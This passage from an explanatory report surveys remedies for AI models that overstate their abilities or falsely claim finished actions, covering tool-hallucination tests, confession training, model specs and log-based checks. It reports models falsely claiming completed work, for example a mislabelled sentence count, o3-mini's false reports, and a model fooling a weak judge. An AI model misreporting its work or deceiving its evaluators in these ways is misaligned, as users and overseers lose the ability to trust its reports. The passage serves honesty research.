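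| Remedy | Hallucination rate, no-tool test | Hallucination rate, distractor test | Score on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction hardly helped. It may work better on a model whose training pushed it less towards calling tools, because a single sentence strongly affected GPT-5-mini's guessing.

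Preference training helped much more, but the model lost about half of the score gain from reasoning training, even though the preference pairs also penalised needless refusals. Both hallucination rates stayed above those of the original Qwen model. Yin's team concludes that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful, but two remedies tested on one small model are too little evidence for that.

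A remedy can also look better than it is if an evaluator always tests it with the same list of tools. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested five existing remedies on two small models, using six versions of the tool list in the prompt. Every version included a suitable tool, but in five of them the researchers changed that tool's name, description or inputs, or added misleading alternatives. The remedies cut the error rate by an average of 8.0 percentage points on the original list but raised it by an average of 2.7 points on the altered lists. No remedy lowered the overall average error rate.

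Recent strong models have this weakness too. With no remedy applied, four of them chose a wrong or unavailable tool in 4% to 9% of cases with the original tool list, and in 20% to 31% when an equivalent tool with a different name replaced the usual one.

The errors seem to come from expectations that models learned in training. When Qi and colleagues removed the tool list, models still called the same tool for a given request in 61% to 78% of attempts on average. The models made many more mistakes when the list conflicted with these expectations. Expectations this specific probably come from software documentation and earlier tool training, since advertisements rarely give exact function names. But the results show that a learned assumption about tools can override accurate information in the prompt, and an assumption learned from hype might do the same.

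The researchers' remedy, EscapeGuard, checks the model's internal activity for signs of such a conflict and then strengthens the model's attention to the tool list. It lowered the average error rate across the six lists by 23.6 points. A company that rents a model through an API couldn't use EscapeGuard, because it wouldn't have access to that internal activity.

Evaluators should also check that a remedy doesn't stop a model from using tools it has. *AgentAbstain* uses a paired design to measure excessive and insufficient abstention together. To test a claim about calendar access, for example, an evaluator could make the same request with and without a calendar tool. A model passes only if it uses the tool when it's available and responds that it can't help when it isn't.

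### Training a model to confess

A model can also learn to correct its claims after it has made them. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after each answer when a system message requested one. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model can be rewarded for admitting that it cheated without losing the reward it got by cheating.

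In one example, a model made a false claim about its completed work. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence that had 11 words, and labelled the other sentences in the same way. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage counts all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in half of the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

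In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the confession reward. This may not hold for errors that are hard to spot. One objection in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* is that a false "this is fine" confession is as hard to check as the original answer.

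Confessions failed mostly when the model was confused or didn't realise that it had made a mistake, so they are a poor remedy for overclaims caused by hype. A model that had wrongly learned from its training text that it could solve a problem would not realise that its claim was false. Confessions should work better on false reports like those of o3-mini, whose private reasoning indicated that it knew it had not done the work.

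The experiment was small, and confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also notes that training the same network to confess could in theory make it worse at its main task, and proposes moving the honest reporting to an add-on that the developer can switch off. The paper describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also became more willing to admit hidden goals, so this kind of honesty can sometimes carry over to very different questions.

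### Written rules

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) named "expressing uncertainty" as one way to limit the damage from a model's errors. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The summary of Anthropic's constitution for Claude is more general and lists "being honest" as part of being broadly ethical, which presumably covers Claude's statements about itself.

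Having such a rule doesn't mean a model follows it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as partly "a target for where we want model behavior to go". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how closely models follow it.

### Tool lists and logs

Deployers usually know exactly which tools a model has and can list them in the system prompt. Lee attributes the false promises of help to deployers giving a model a job without stating its limits. At the water park, the prompt could have said, "You can't contact anyone. Tell guests to speak to a lifeguard or call the police themselves." Lee proposes stating such limits but did not test whether this reduces false promises.

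The flight scenes hint that telling a model who can act might help. When a passenger with a coffee burn spoke to the assistant alone, Llama made false claims in 33% of its replies and Qwen in 95%. When a crew member was also in the conversation, the rates fell to 0% and 35%. But Gemma's rate rose slightly, and Grok's went from 0% to 100%, so deployers would have to test any such wording on the model they use.

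A list can also go out of date. If a company connects a calendar and forgets to update the prompt, an otherwise accurate model will wrongly deny having access to the calendar. Deployers can avoid this by generating the list from the same settings that connect the tools.

Deployers can check a model's claims about completed actions against a log, since the software that runs its tools can record every call and its result. A checking program could look for statements such as "I've set a reminder" in each reply and hold back the reply if the log has no matching call that succeeded. It should check the result as well as the call, because a model may report success after a tool has returned an error. For a promise such as "I'll notify the police", the program would instead have to check whether any connected tool could do that.

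Recognising the claims is harder. Lee's team built a classifier to find claims of impossible actions, but its agreement with human labels ranged from about 70% to 95% depending on the model, and people had to recheck all of its labels. A checker would let false claims through if it missed many of them, and would block accurate replies if it flagged harmless sentences such as "our staff can call the police". It would not catch false claims about ability or knowledge, such as "I can solve this", because a tool log contains nothing to check them against.
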